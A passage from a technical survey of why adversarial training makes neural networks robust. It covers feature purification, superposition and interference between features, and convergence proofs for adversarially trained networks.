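They compare the process to a lottery, because the initial weights alone determine which features a neuron can learn. Even though $m$ is only slightly larger than $d$, every feature has at least one winning neuron with high probability.

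### Where the dense mixture comes from

Once the neurons have specialised, the loss begins to fall and each winning neuron grows along its own feature. It also gains a little weight on every other feature. The label is the sign of a sum over all active features, so each of them is slightly more likely than not to agree with the label. When a neuron fires on an input, the gradient step adds a multiple of $yx$ to its weights, so these small agreements accumulate in the weights.

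To see this, consider the direction $\mathbf{M}w^\star = \sum_j w^\star_j\mathbf{M}_j$, which combines all the features. The average push along it in one step is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell'\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{neuron } i \text{ fires}]\cdot\Big|\sum_j w^\star_j z_j\Big|\Big],$$

where $\ell'$ measures how steeply the loss falls as the score of the correct label rises. None of the three factors can be negative, so the push never reverses.

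A specialised neuron fires on a share $k/d$ of inputs, and the total update to its weights is spread over $d$ features, so each weight grows by about $k/d^2$ per step. The training objective also penalises large weights, which shrinks each weight by a fraction of about $1/d$ per step. By this rough calculation, the two effects balance when the weight on each of the other features is about $k/d$.

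Theorem 5.2 confirms this form, up to factors of $d^c$ for a small constant $c$. For a number of neurons proportional to $d$, the weights after clean training are approximately, up to scale and sign,

$$w_i \approx \underbrace{\mathbf{M}_j}_{\text{pure feature}} + \underbrace{\Theta\Big(\frac kd\Big)\sum_{j'\ne j} w^\star_{j'}\mathbf{M}_{j'}}_{\text{dense mixture}}.$$

In the example, the mixture has a weight of 0.0025 on each of the other 9,999 features and a total length of about 0.25, compared with 1 for the pure feature.

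Gradient descent adds the mixture because the mixture correlates with the label locally, even when the noise is too strong for the mixture alone to classify inputs. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, continued clean training adds the mixture again even when it starts from pure features. Clean training similarly brought errors back when Gilmer and colleagues started from an error-free boundary in their concentric-spheres experiment.

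### How an attack uses the mixture

On a clean input, the mixture contributes about $0.0025$ to a neuron's match, whereas the neuron's own feature contributes $0.2$ when present. The mixture therefore has almost no effect on clean accuracy, and clean training does little to remove it.

An attacker can do much more by moving the input along all the features at once:

$$\delta = -\tau\, y\, \frac{\mathbf{M}w^\star}{\|\mathbf{M}w^\star\|_2}.$$

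This perturbation changes each feature by only $\tau/100$, but the mixture adds up the 9,999 changes, which shifts each firing neuron by $0.25\tau$. With about 25 neurons firing, the output shifts by $6.25\tau$, or $\tau k^2/\sqrt d$ in general. The same perturbation would shift the output of a network with pure features by $0.25\tau$. An attack on the clean-trained network therefore succeeds once $\tau$ is around $\sqrt d/k^2 = 0.16$.

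Theorem 5.1 makes this precise for $k = d^{0.36}$. With high probability, clean training produces a network whose error on new clean inputs approaches zero as $d$ grows. But the perturbation above causes an error on almost every input for every $\tau \ge 1/k^{0.5+10c}$, where $c$ is a small positive constant. This remains true with unlimited training data and a number of training steps that grows faster than any polynomial in $d$, so overfitting isn't the cause.

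The attack direction depends on the dictionary and the labelling rule, but not on the network's initial weights. The same perturbation therefore fools any network trained this way, which may be another reason adversarial examples transfer. This doesn't explain Nakkiran's perturbations, which fooled one network and hardly any others.

### What adversarial training removes

Theorem 5.3 covers adversarial training that starts from the clean-trained weights and uses perturbations of ℓ2 norm at most $\tau$, where $\tau \le 1/k^{0.5+c}$. After about $k^{2+c}/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the step size, it guarantees three things with high probability.

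- **Resistance to the training attack.** The error on new inputs under the attack used in training tends to zero as $d$ grows. This holds for any attack algorithm that meets mild technical conditions.
- **Resistance to every attack.** If the training attack is FGM, the error under the worst perturbation of length at most $\tau$ also tends to zero:

$$\Pr\big[\text{some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_2\le\tau \text{ gives } \mathrm{sign}(f(x+\delta))\ne y\big] = o(1).$$

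- **Small changes in the weights.** The sum of the squared changes to all weight vectors is a vanishing fraction of the sum of their squared lengths.

A weak training attack guarantees only the resistance to that attack, because the network can withstand it without losing all of its dense mixture.

The mixture shrinks because a gradient step on an attacked input adds a multiple of $y(x+\delta)$ instead of $yx$. In the example, the clean part pushes each firing neuron towards the dense direction by about 0.008. At first, the FGM perturbation lies mostly along the same direction but against the label, so with $\tau = 0.1$ it contributes about −0.08, which is ten times as strong as the clean push. As the mixture shrinks, the perturbation turns towards the features that are active in the input.

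Random noise of length 0.1 would barely affect the mixture, because the noise's component along the dense direction is typically only 0.001 and is equally likely to point toward or away from the label.

### Why one perturbation per input is enough

In this model, adversarial training uses only one FGM perturbation per input at each step, yet the final network withstands every perturbation within the limit. One is enough because the gradient gives the worst perturbation of a linear function exactly, and the network is nearly linear at this scale. For almost all inputs, a perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\tau$ has so little effect on which neurons fire that the output is a linear function of $\delta$, up to an error of order $1/\log d$.

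The proof of Corollary F.2 uses this to guarantee robustness. If the correct label still has a margin of at least 10 after the FGM perturbation, then for large $d$ the linear approximation gives a margin of at least 9 at the same point. No other perturbation of that length makes the approximate margin lower, so the true margin is at least 8 for every such perturbation.

Near-linearity explains why the region around one input is safe, as the covering explanation assumes. The feature explanation accounts for why new inputs are also safe. The same dense direction makes nearly every input vulnerable, so removing it from the neurons protects inputs that weren't in the training set.

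Real networks often don't stay this close to linear, so training with FGM can leave them vulnerable to PGD attacks. In the purification model, this can't happen within the proved limit.

### How large the proved gap is

The theorems show only a small gap between clean and adversarial training. Clean training fails near $\sqrt d/k^2$, while adversarial training works up to nearly $1/\sqrt k$. The ratio of these limits is $k^{1.5}/\sqrt d$, so the proof separates the two methods only when $k$ is greater than $d^{1/3}$. The convergence proof also needs $k$ to stay below about $d^{0.4}$. For $d = 10{,}000$, $k$ must therefore be between about 22 and 40. The ratio is 1.25 for $k = 25$ and about 2.5 for $k = 40$.

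Even at the upper end of the allowed range, the ratio grows only like $d^{0.1}$, so a tenfold gap would need about $10^{10}$ dimensions. Corollary F.3 gives 99.9% robust accuracy for adversarial training and 0.01% for clean training, but only for sufficiently large $d$. The example with $k = 25$ illustrates the mechanism, but the theorems ignore constants, so they don't prove a difference at that size.

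Theorem 5.4 gives a similar result for ℓ∞ perturbations if the dictionary satisfies an extra condition. This condition holds, for example, when each feature involves few input values and each input value is involved in few features. Networks fail against perturbations of size about $1/k^2$ after clean training, but are robust up to about $1/k^{1.75}$ after adversarial training. For $k = 25$, these sizes are 0.0016 and 0.0036.

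### Simpler models that no training makes robust

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that some simpler models can't be robust on this kind of data, however they are trained. One of these is the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network by its first-order expansion around its random initial weights. Training changes only how this model combines fixed random features, so it can't purify them.

The lower bound (Theorem 5.6, stated in full as Theorem G.1) uses the easiest version of the task, with no noise and each feature equal to one input value. A linear classifier makes no errors on the clean data. But for a kernel with at most $d^C$ random neurons, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that ℓ∞ perturbations of size $d^{-c}$ cause an error on at least about half of inputs. This holds for every choice of trained weights and for $k$ between $d^{c/100}$ and $d^{0.5-c/100}$. At the lower end of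 this range, the perturbation has size $1/k^{100}$, far below the limit of about $1/k^{1.75}$ in Theorem 5.4.

The proof uses a perturbation $\delta$ for which the kernel gives $z+\delta$ and $-z+\delta$ the same label for most inputs $z$. Since $z$ and $-z$ are equally common and have opposite correct labels, one of the two answers is wrong whenever they match. Corollary 5.7 extends the bound to polynomials of any constant degree, because the kernel can represent them.

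Intuitively, such models can't set weak signals to zero as a threshold does. But the bound isn't useful in practice, because the proof requires a constant $c$ of at most 1/200,000. At that value, $d$ would have to be about $10^{200{,}000}$ before the perturbation size $d^{-c}$ fell to 0.1.

### Checks on AlexNet and ResNet-34

Real networks have many layers and nobody knows their dictionary, so Allen-Zhu and Li tested for purification indirectly. They first checked whether starting from clean-trained weights affects the outcome. They trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and tested it against the same kind of attack used in training. Each cell gives accuracy under attack, with clean accuracy in brackets.

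| Attack limit | Clean training | Adversarial, random start | Adversarial, clean-trained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.0% (93.9%) | 61.4% (82.3%) | 61.9% (83.9%) |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.0% (93.9%) | 45.7% (71.6%) | 46.0% (73.7%) |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.0% (93.9%) | 59.8% (78.3%) | 60.0% (79.2%) |
| ℓ2, 1 | 0.0% (93.9%) | 42.3% (64.3%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

The choice of starting weights made almost no difference. The attacks took only seven steps under ℓ∞ and four under ℓ2, so robust accuracy is probably lower than these figures.

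To see how much the weights change, they studied one layer of ResNet-34 at a time:

1. They trained the whole network adversarially for 50 passes through the data.
2. They froze all layers below the chosen one and reset that layer and everything above it to random weights.
3. They trained the reset layers on clean pictures.
4. They trained the same layers adversarially, until robust accuracy returned to its earlier level.

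After clean training (step 3), clean accuracy was above 80%, but robust accuracy was 0%, even though the frozen lower layers came from a robust network. After adversarial training (step 4), robust accuracy was above 42% and clean accuracy above 65%. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how far each neuron's weights had turned by the cosine similarity

$$\theta(w,w') = \frac{|\langle w,w'\rangle|}{\|w\|_2\|w'\|_2}.$$

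For most neurons, the similarity between the clean-trained and adversarially trained weights was high, about 0.8 or more. The similarity of either to the random initial weights was low, about 0.2 or less, and so was the similarity between different neurons. The paper reports the same pattern for AlexNet. Clean training had evidently determined most of each neuron's final direction.

A similarity of 0.8 is weaker than the theorem's result, in which the similarity tends to 1. Two unit weight vectors with a similarity of 0.8 are 0.63 apart. Allen-Zhu and Li also stopped the last stage as soon as robustness returned, usually in fewer than 50 passes, because neurons can drift or swap roles in longer training. The experiment shows that small or moderate changes are enough for robustness, but an ordinary full training run may change the weights more.

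They also tested whether the attacks are dense. If purification is right, attacks on a clean-trained network should combine many features, and attacks on a robust one only a few. They reconstructed both kinds of attack from the filters of adversarially trained networks, and the attacks on clean-trained networks did need more filters. Those attacks lay almost entirely within the filters' span, so the filters could represent them. But the comparison may favour the robust network, because an attack that follows that network's gradient is already a combination of its first-layer filters.

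The adversarially trained filters could reconstruct natural pictures from fewer components than clean-trained filters. For AlexNet, reconstructions used at most 4.05% of the features on average. This supports the assumption that pictures are sparse combinations of features, but it doesn't confirm the model's assumption about how the label depends on those features.

### What the assumptions contribute

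The perpendicular dictionary strengthens the result by ruling out two possible sources of the dense mixture. The mixture can't come from correlations between features, because the features don't overlap. It also can't come from superposition, where a model represents more features than it has dimensions, because this model has exactly one dimension per feature. Allen-Zhu and Li say the results extend to features that are only nearly perpendicular.

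The bias schedule is more restrictive. In the main proof, Allen-Zhu and Li raise the biases by hand, equally for all neurons, instead of training them by gradient descent. They stop at $1/k^{0.5001}$, about the strength of a weak active feature, so the thresholds that a robust classifier needs are partly built in. They reply that trainable biases would grow by themselves if some of the noise came in large enough spikes, and that neurons in a real network also fire more rarely as clean training proceeds. Clean training still produces a fragile network with these favourable biases, so the schedule doesn't cause the fragility.

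The purification result applies to adversarial training that starts from a clean-trained network. In practice, adversarial training usually starts from random weights, when there is no dense mixture to remove. Allen-Zhu and Li expect it to prevent the mixture from forming in that case, but they don't prove this. They chose the clean-trained start partly because two networks trained separately are hard to compare neuron by neuron. The similar accuracies in the table don't show that both starts lead to the same features.

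The fragility also depends on the data. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that on some simple tasks, such as separating well-behaved Gaussian clouds with a linear rule, clean training reaches the best possible robust accuracy. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) shows that in a ReLU network with just two hidden neurons, gradient descent does move towards a robust margin, but provably slowly. Real networks may therefore be fragile partly because training stops too early.

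### Purifying features or suppressing them

Allen-Zhu and Li claim that adversarial training neither adds robust features nor removes fragile ones, but Li and Li prove in a different model that it strengthens robust features and suppresses the learning of fragile ones. Much of this disagreement comes from the data they assume. Li and Li's model includes fragile features. In Allen-Zhu and Li's purification model, every feature that is present has a strength of at least $1/\sqrt k$, which is more than the attacker's whole budget, so the dictionary contains no fragile feature to remove.

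The two papers also use the word "feature" differently. Allen-Zhu and Li use it for a neuron's weight vector, while Li and Li use it for a component of the data. The dense direction is a non-robust feature as defined by Ilyas and colleagues, whose definition concerns properties of the input. The sign of an input's component along this direction matches the label on every clean input if there is no noise, and on about 75% of them if the noise has length 1. A perturbation of length about 0.01 is enough to cancel a component of typical size. Removing the dense mixture from the neurons therefore also suppresses a non-robust feature in this sense.

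Experiments can still distinguish the two explanations by measuring how far adversarial training turns the weights. In Li and Li's model, the weights of a clean-trained network point mainly along fragile features, so making it robust would require a large turn, whereas under purification a small one is enough. The weight measurements on ResNet-34 favour purification. So does Li and Li's own test on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training only slightly improved accuracy on pictures rebuilt from robust features. The shift from object neurons to colour and texture neurons that Chen and colleagues found in GoogLeNet fits purification less well, though they didn't start adversarial training from the clean-trained weights.

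In other small models, adversarial training can change which features a network uses, not just clean up existing ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features, and suggests that they do so because each feature an attacker can flip adds to the loss. When every training example is learnable, adversarial training aligns at least one filter in Lee and Chung's network with the robust feature, and the network memorises hardly any noise.

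The three-class linear model of Wei and colleagues suggests how purification and suppression could both occur. In that model, adversarial training drops the features that classes share if the limit on attack size is above a threshold, but leaves them with a positive weight if it is below. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem covers only attacks weaker than every feature in the dictionary. If real pictures contain features of different strengths, a small limit may mostly purify the network's neurons, and a larger one may also make the network drop the features that the attacker can now reverse.

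## Does it reduce interference between features that share neurons?

Allen-Zhu and Li's network has a dimension for every feature, yet clean training still leaves dense mixtures in its weights. Real networks may have another weakness, because they probably represent far more features than they have dimensions. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from a layer with 512 dimensions. Some researchers argue that this crowding is a major cause of adversarial examples and that adversarial training reduces it.

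### Three features in two dimensions

A common simplification treats a layer's activations as a sum of feature directions, $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, a vector of length 1. Projecting $h$ onto $v_i$ gives a readout of feature $i$:

$$v_i\cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j\ne i} a_j\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, which is possible even when features share neurons. For example, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) use the same two neurons but are perpendicular. A layer with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, so if there are more than $m$ features, some directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as an arrangement in which directions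 overlap but a decoder can still recover each feature to a given accuracy.

Now store three features in two dimensions by spacing their directions 120° apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0),\qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Every pair has a dot product of −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the output is exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, their readouts are only 0.5 each. The arrangement therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once.

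An attacker can exploit the overlap by adding a little of several absent features. If only feature 1 is present, adding 0.1 each of features 2 and 3 lowers the readout of feature 1 from 1 to 0.9, although the amount of feature 1 hasn't changed. If the three features had perpendicular directions, as they could in three dimensions, the readout would stay at 1.

The effect grows as more features share the same number of dimensions. The squares of a feature's dot products with all the features, including itself, add up on average to at least the number of features divided by the number of dimensions. For 100 features in 20 dimensions this is 5, with 1 coming from the feature itself and 4 from the other 99. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread over those 99 features at about 0.01 each, can then shift the readout by $0.1\times\sqrt4 = 0.2$. Natural inputs rarely contain such a combination of faint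 features, so training on clean inputs does little to guard against it.

### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments. Their networks squeeze 100 features through 20 hidden units and try to reconstruct them:

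$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions. A column has length of about 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared weights roughly counts the represented features. Dividing by the number of hidden units gives features per dimension:

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{20}.$$

A value above 1 means superposition, and a network that represented all 100 features would score 5.

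Gorton and Lewis first varied superposition to measure its effect on robustness. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, with each feature present in 10% to 100% of inputs. Networks trained on sparser data stored more features per dimension. They attacked each network with one gradient step whose length was 10% of the input's norm, and measured vulnerability as the resulting error relative to that of a network without superposition. Vulnerability generally rose with features per dimension. Sparsity also changes the test inputs, which complicates the comparison, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks with more superposition look *more* robust, because fewer ReLUs are active on sparse inputs.

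They then trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs to see how changing robustness affects superposition. These networks were less vulnerable to attack and stored fewer features per dimension at a given sparsity. In one pair of networks they compared in detail, average interference between features was about twice as high after clean training as after adversarial training. The robust networks arranged their remaining features in much the same patterns as the clean-trained ones.

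Two results don't fit a simple link between the amount of superposition and vulnerability. Vulnerability dropped when networks stored features in pairs, with the two features pointing in opposite directions along one dimension. This may be because raising one feature pushes the other's readout below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are harder to exploit than others with the same amount of superposition.

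### Deriving the attack from the arrangement

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, work out how the arrangement determines the attack. In their task, each input value is evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, $h = W_e x$, and scores class $c$ by $w_c\cdot h$. To turn class $s$ into class $t$, an attacker must raise the difference between their scores. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by

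$$(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta.$$

The strongest attack $\delta$ of a fixed ℓ2 length is parallel to $W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$ (Proposition 1). It therefore changes input $i$ in proportion to $v_i\cdot(w_t-w_s)$, where $v_i$ is the direction in which the network stores that input.

Suppose three classes share two dimensions, each class is stored and scored along the same direction, and an attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. Let $v_1 = (1,0)$ and $v_2 = (0,1)$, so the attack moves along $v_2 - v_1 = (-1,1)$. If $v_3 = (0.71, 0.71)$, its dot product with the attack direction is zero, and the attack does not change the evidence for class 3. If $v_3 = (0.71, -0.71)$, the dot product is −1.41, and the attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by more than it changes the evidence for class 1 or class 2, even though both networks use the same two dimensions.

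In the trained networks, PGD perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. This is expected, since the formula gives the best attack on any linear network, with or without superposition. But a version with a ReLU after the scores gave similar results.

The formula also explains why some attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves every dot product unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks (Proposition 2). The training data determine how similar the arrangements are. When evidence for different classes appeared independently, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when evidence for the classes appeared in fixed pairs, and 98% when each class tended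 to appear with its neighbours in a ring. Nakkiran's perturbations, which hardly ever transferred, might exploit overlaps specific to one network.

To test whether superposition causes the vulnerability, Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes. It learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer. A network that adds up the evidence correctly can't make that error, so the result follows almost directly from the task.

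They also varied the number of classes per dimension. The table gives accuracy under attack at ε = 0.2.

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Moving right along a row adds classes as well as superposition, and more classes alone could make classification more fragile. Comparing networks with similar numbers of classes largely removes this problem. Accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, but 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. So crowding the features does make these small networks easier to attack.

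### Does adversarial training reduce superposition in image networks?

Nobody knows the full list of features in an image network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each of a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a large set. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 perturbation limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because crowded features should be harder to separate, and say they can't think of another explanation for the lower error.

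One possible explanation is that adversarial training makes the activations vary along fewer directions. An autoencoder would then have less to reconstruct, even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

They also found that attacked pictures activate more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage of a ResNet18, the average rose from 126 on clean pictures to 351 under PGD. We would expect this if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might also need more features to describe any unusual activations.

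Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, report that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They calculate each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

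On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, PGD training increased the effective number of features by up to a factor of two when networks separated two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% with ten classes. Networks with one hidden layer of eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, but late layers gained up to four times as many. The gain in late layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

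Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features to become robust, while networks without it drop them. This could explain why their results differ from Gorton and Lewis's, since separating 1,000 ImageNet classes leaves a ResNet18 little spare capacity. The two papers also use different measures. $F$ rises whenever a network uses its features more evenly, even if their directions overlap no more than before, so a higher $F$ doesn't necessarily mean more interference. Still, Bereska and colleagues' results are evidence against the claim that adversarial training always works by reducing the number of features in superposition.

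### Fewer features to store

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, by independent researcher Adam Elimadi, proposes that adversarial training drops non-robust features, leaving the network fewer to store. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 to represent robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At two of these levels, clean training dropped none, so the network had room for all 100.

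The match is exact, but the set-up makes it likely. The attack's limit is 10% of the average input norm, which is about 1 when each feature is present in 12% of inputs. A faint feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can erase or reverse it while staying well within the limit, but can only weaken a strong one. Li and Li made a similar assumption when they set the attacker's limit between the strengths of their two kinds of feature.

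Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from a range in which adversarial training consistently drops more features than clean training. Both kinds of training drop most features on much denser data and keep them all on much sparser data. The proposal therefore describes something that can happen when space is limited and features differ in strength, but doesn't always.

The only evidence so far from a larger network is indirect. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared two versions of the language model GPT-2 Small, one given further clean training and the other further adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the adversarially trained version's activations with 2.65% less error, and 26% fewer of the autoencoder's features were active on a test task. The comparison doesn't show whether the missing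 features were fragile.

### Cause or by-product?

The toy experiments can't easily distinguish the effect of less interference from the effect of fewer features. Gorton and Lewis's networks always have 20 hidden units, so features per dimension can fall only if a network represents fewer features or represents them more weakly. Dropping a feature can help because attacks on it no longer affect the output and because it no longer interferes with the readouts of other features. Only the second benefit depends on superposition. The first might explain why adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their superposition.

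Repeating Elimadi's experiment with 100 hidden units would be one way to separate the two explanations, because every feature could then have its own dimension. If adversarial training still dropped the 70 faint features, the reason would be that the attacker can reverse them, and the lower superposition in the smaller network would be a by-product of dropping them.

A direct test in a real network would reduce superposition without adversarial training and then measure robustness. Stevinson and colleagues did something close to this on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They varied the width of the layer just before the class scores. The average overlap between the directions for the ten classes was 0.61 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.12 when it had ten. The overlaps helped predict which other classes' scores an attack would change.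 The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten.

Yet the networks with less overlap were barely more robust. Accuracy under PGD attacks limited to 2/255 was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Interference in that layer shaped the attacks, but removing most of it didn't stop them. Earlier layers may still have contained plenty of superposition, which could be enough for an attack to succeed. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem supports this caution, because their clean-trained network is fragile without any superposition.

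*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes a method that makes a language model's features closer to perpendicular, but leaves open whether this would make the model less vulnerable to attack. Until someone tries this kind of intervention throughout a network, the evidence that lower superposition *causes* robustness comes from toy networks, where the features are known in advance and the experimenter can change the width or the data.

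## Does adversarial training provably reach a robust network, and how large must it be?

Every explanation so far assumes that adversarial training achieves its objective, at least on the training images. Researchers have observed this in image networks but haven't proved it. They have proved it for extremely wide networks and for linear classifiers. Other theorems give a minimum size for any network that fits noisy labels with a smooth function.

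### Why convergence isn't obvious

Even clean training has no general guarantee, because the loss isn't a convex function of the weights. Gradient descent could stall at a poor solution where no small change helps. Adversarial training adds another difficulty. An attack algorithm $A$ only approximates the worst perturbation, so training actually reduces

$$L_A(W) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(W, A(W,x_i)),\, y_i\big),$$

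where $W$ stands for the weights and $A(W,x_i)$ is the attacked version of picture $x_i$. A slight change in the weights can send the attack to a completely different perturbation, so this loss can jump. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, point out that the usual convergence proofs for wide networks therefore don't apply.

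### Training as a game against the attack

The proof starts from the fact that a very wide network can fit its training data while each neuron's weights hardly move, because many tiny changes add up in the output. As long as the weights stay close to their random starting values, the output is almost a linear function of the weights, so the loss on any *fixed* set of attacked pictures is almost convex.

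The attacked pictures change at every step, though. Gao and colleagues deal with this by borrowing from online learning, where a learner faces a new loss function in each round and an opponent may choose it. In round $t$ the attack supplies pictures $\tilde x_i^t$, which define

$$L_t(W) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(W,\tilde x_i^t),\, y_i\big).$$

The learner incurs the loss $L_t(W_t)$ and takes a gradient step on $L_t$. Now compare it with any fixed weights $W^*$. Whenever $W^*$ does better on the current pictures, convexity ensures that a small enough gradient step moves the learner closer to $W^*$. The distance can't shrink below zero, so the learner can't keep doing much worse than $W^*$. If the losses are convex, the starting distance is $D$, no gradient is longer than $G$, and the learner takes $T$ steps of size $D/(G\sqrt T)$, then

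$$\frac1T\sum_{t} L_t(W_t) \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t} L_t(W^*) + \frac{DG}{\sqrt T}.$$

The left side is the average loss under the training attack. On the right, $L_t(W^*)$ can't exceed the loss of $W^*$ under the worst perturbations, because the attacked pictures always lie in the perturbation set. Therefore, if some nearby weights are robust, training reaches a low loss under this attack, whatever perturbations it picks. Halving the last term takes four times as many steps.

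Theorem 4.1 makes this precise for a ReLU network with $H$ hidden layers of width $m$. Let $R$ measure how far the weights may move and let $\kappa$ be the permitted gap in loss. The theorem requires

$$m \ge \max\Big\{\Theta\Big(\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\kappa^7}\Big),\ \Theta(d^2)\Big\}.$$

With high probability, training then finds weights whose loss under the training attack is at most $\kappa$ above the lowest worst-case loss in the neighbourhood. For $R = 1$, $H = 3$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the first term is about $4\times10^{14}$ neurons per layer, ignoring constants. The proof also requires training to pull the weights back whenever they leave the neighbourhood, which practitioners don't do. A second theorem avoids this step for two-layer networks with smooth activation functions.

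The neighbourhood must also contain a robust network. Gao and colleagues prove that it does for two-layer networks, provided that the perturbation sets of pictures with different labels don't overlap and that the infinitely wide version of the network can fit the attacked data. Together, the two results imply that adversarial training can bring the loss under the training attack as close to zero as desired (Corollary 5.1). But the width their proof requires may grow exponentially with the input dimension.

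### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem holds for any attack used in training, even one that does nothing, in which case it guarantees only that clean training fits clean pictures. It is therefore compatible with catastrophic overfitting. The proof relies on the network being nearly linear in its weights, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's guarantee against every attack after FGM training relied on near-linearity in the input.

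The guarantee also covers only the training images, so it doesn't contradict Allen-Zhu and Li's lower bound for neural tangent kernels, which describe networks whose weights stay near their starting values. Such a network may resist attacks on its training images and still fail on new inputs.

Staying near the starting weights also rules out most of what the feature explanation describes, because neurons that hardly change direction can't learn or clean up features. The weights of real networks do move further than this, as Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements on ResNet-34 showed. The convergence proof therefore supports the part of the covering explanation that concerns the training points, but the training it describes probably differs from training in practice.

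### Narrower networks

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, reduced the required width from exponential to polynomial in the input dimension. Their proof covers ordinary two-layer ReLU networks and needs no step that pulls the weights back. It assumes that all inputs have length 1 and that every two training inputs are at least $\Delta$ apart, where $\Delta$ exceeds twice the attack limit ε. The required width is then a polynomial in

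$$d \quad\text{and}\quad \Big(\frac n\kappa\Big)^{1/(\Delta(\Delta-2\varepsilon))}.$$

Random inputs in high dimensions are about 1.22 apart, so with ε = 0.05 the exponent is a harmless 0.73 or so. If the closest pair were only 0.2 apart, the exponent would be 50, and for 50,000 training images and $\kappa = 0.1$ the second quantity would be about $10^{285}$. Zhang and colleagues measured distances in CIFAR-10 and found that very few images have a close neighbour, so one could leave those images out of training.

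To show that a robust network exists near the starting weights, they construct one that approximates

$$f^*(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, q(x_i\cdot x).$$

Here $q$ is a polynomial that is close to 1 when $x$ is near $x_i$ and close to 0 otherwise. The function gives each training point's label in a region around that point and roughly zero elsewhere, so it is a covering solution in the strict sense. Training may find a different function, but the proof doesn't show that it finds a better one.

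### Linear classifiers reach a large margin sooner

For linear classifiers, mathematicians can follow the weights themselves, not just the loss. Suppose a linear classifier with weights $w$ labels every training example correctly. Its margin is

$$\min_i \frac{y_i\, w\cdot x_i}{\|w\|_2},$$

the smallest ℓ2 change that makes it mislabel a training example. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin any linear classifier can achieve on the data.

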